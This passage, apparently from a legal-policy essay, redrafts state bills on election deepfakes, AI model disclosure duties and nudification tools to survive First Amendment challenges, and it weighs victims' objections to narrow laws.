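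| "Parody must carry a label in the largest type on screen." | Deleted | *Kohls v. Bonta* struck down such a label |
| "Candidates and broadcasters are exempt." | Deleted | The California and Hawaii rulings faulted unequal treatment of speakers |
| "Any voter may sue." | "The attorney general may sue, and so may a voter who lost a vote because of the statement." | *Kohls v. Bonta* suggested limiting suits to people the speech harmed |

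The redraft no longer mentions AI. If it covered only AI fakes, the same lie in a printed leaflet would be legal, and a judge could ask why the state treated the two differently. But some states already have such a law, as Hawaii did, so the bill might add nothing.

It also doesn't cover a fake video of a popular retired governor endorsing a candidate just before a primary. The video may change votes without misstating any voting rule, and it probably doesn't defame the governor if the candidate is respectable. The governor might sue over the use of her likeness, but only after the primary.

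#### A model disclosure duty

| Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Every developer shall publish on its website" | "A developer that offers a model to consumers in this state shall post on its sign-up page" | The AB 2013 ruling treated information that helps people choose a product as commercial speech |
| "a complete account of its training data," | "the dates when it collected its training data, the names of datasets it bought, and whether the data include users' conversations." | AB 2013's list of topics helped it survive an early vagueness claim |
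| "an assessment of the model's biases," | "It shall send the attorney general the name and score of each bias test it has run." | *X Corp. v. Bonta* applied strict scrutiny to reports that required opinions; *Stolfi* upheld factual reports |
| "and the words 'This model may have learned from stolen work.'" | Deleted | The conflict minerals ruling rejected a compelled moral label |
| No protection for trade secrets | "It may send a trade secret to the attorney general instead of posting it, and the attorney general shall keep it confidential." | xAI claimed that AB 2013 took its secrets, though it lost its early motion |

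Posting the facts on the sign-up page connects them to a transaction more closely than AB 2013 does. The line about bias tests keeps the score but drops the developer's interpretation of it, so the developer does not have to define fairness.

Under this version, a developer that suspects its hiring software disfavors older applicants could avoid having a score to report by not testing it. A state could separately require developers to run a particular test, which regulates conduct more than speech, but legislators would then have to choose a test and defend it.

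### The objection from victims

Victims can fairly object that narrow laws apply too late and do not cover the companies that make the tools. Once someone has shared an image, the copies may be impossible to retrieve, and the person who made it may be anonymous. Minnesota aimed its nudification law at the companies partly for these reasons.

The usual reply is that a broad law protects nobody while a court is blocking it. AB 2839 was fully in effect for fifteen days. Minnesota's nudification law took effect on August 1, 2026, and an appeals court blocked it on October 2. Techdirt complains that legislators ignored the "clear roadmap" the state's supreme court had given them in *Casillas*. Prosecutors can still use the intimate-image law upheld in that case. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a bad statute may also produce a precedent that makes better ones harder to defend.

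This reply supports careful drafting, but it does not show that states should leave tools unregulated. A narrower tool law could cover companies that advertise software for digitally undressing people without their consent, because the advertising is evidence of their intent. For general-purpose models, a state could penalize companies only for failing to act on reports of forbidden images. The state should keep these rules in a separate act from its ban on sharing the images, so that a ruling against the rules does not affect the ban.

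Even under such a law, the first woman whose picture a man altered with a general-purpose tool would have no claim against the company. She could sue only the man, and only if he had shared the picture and she could find him.
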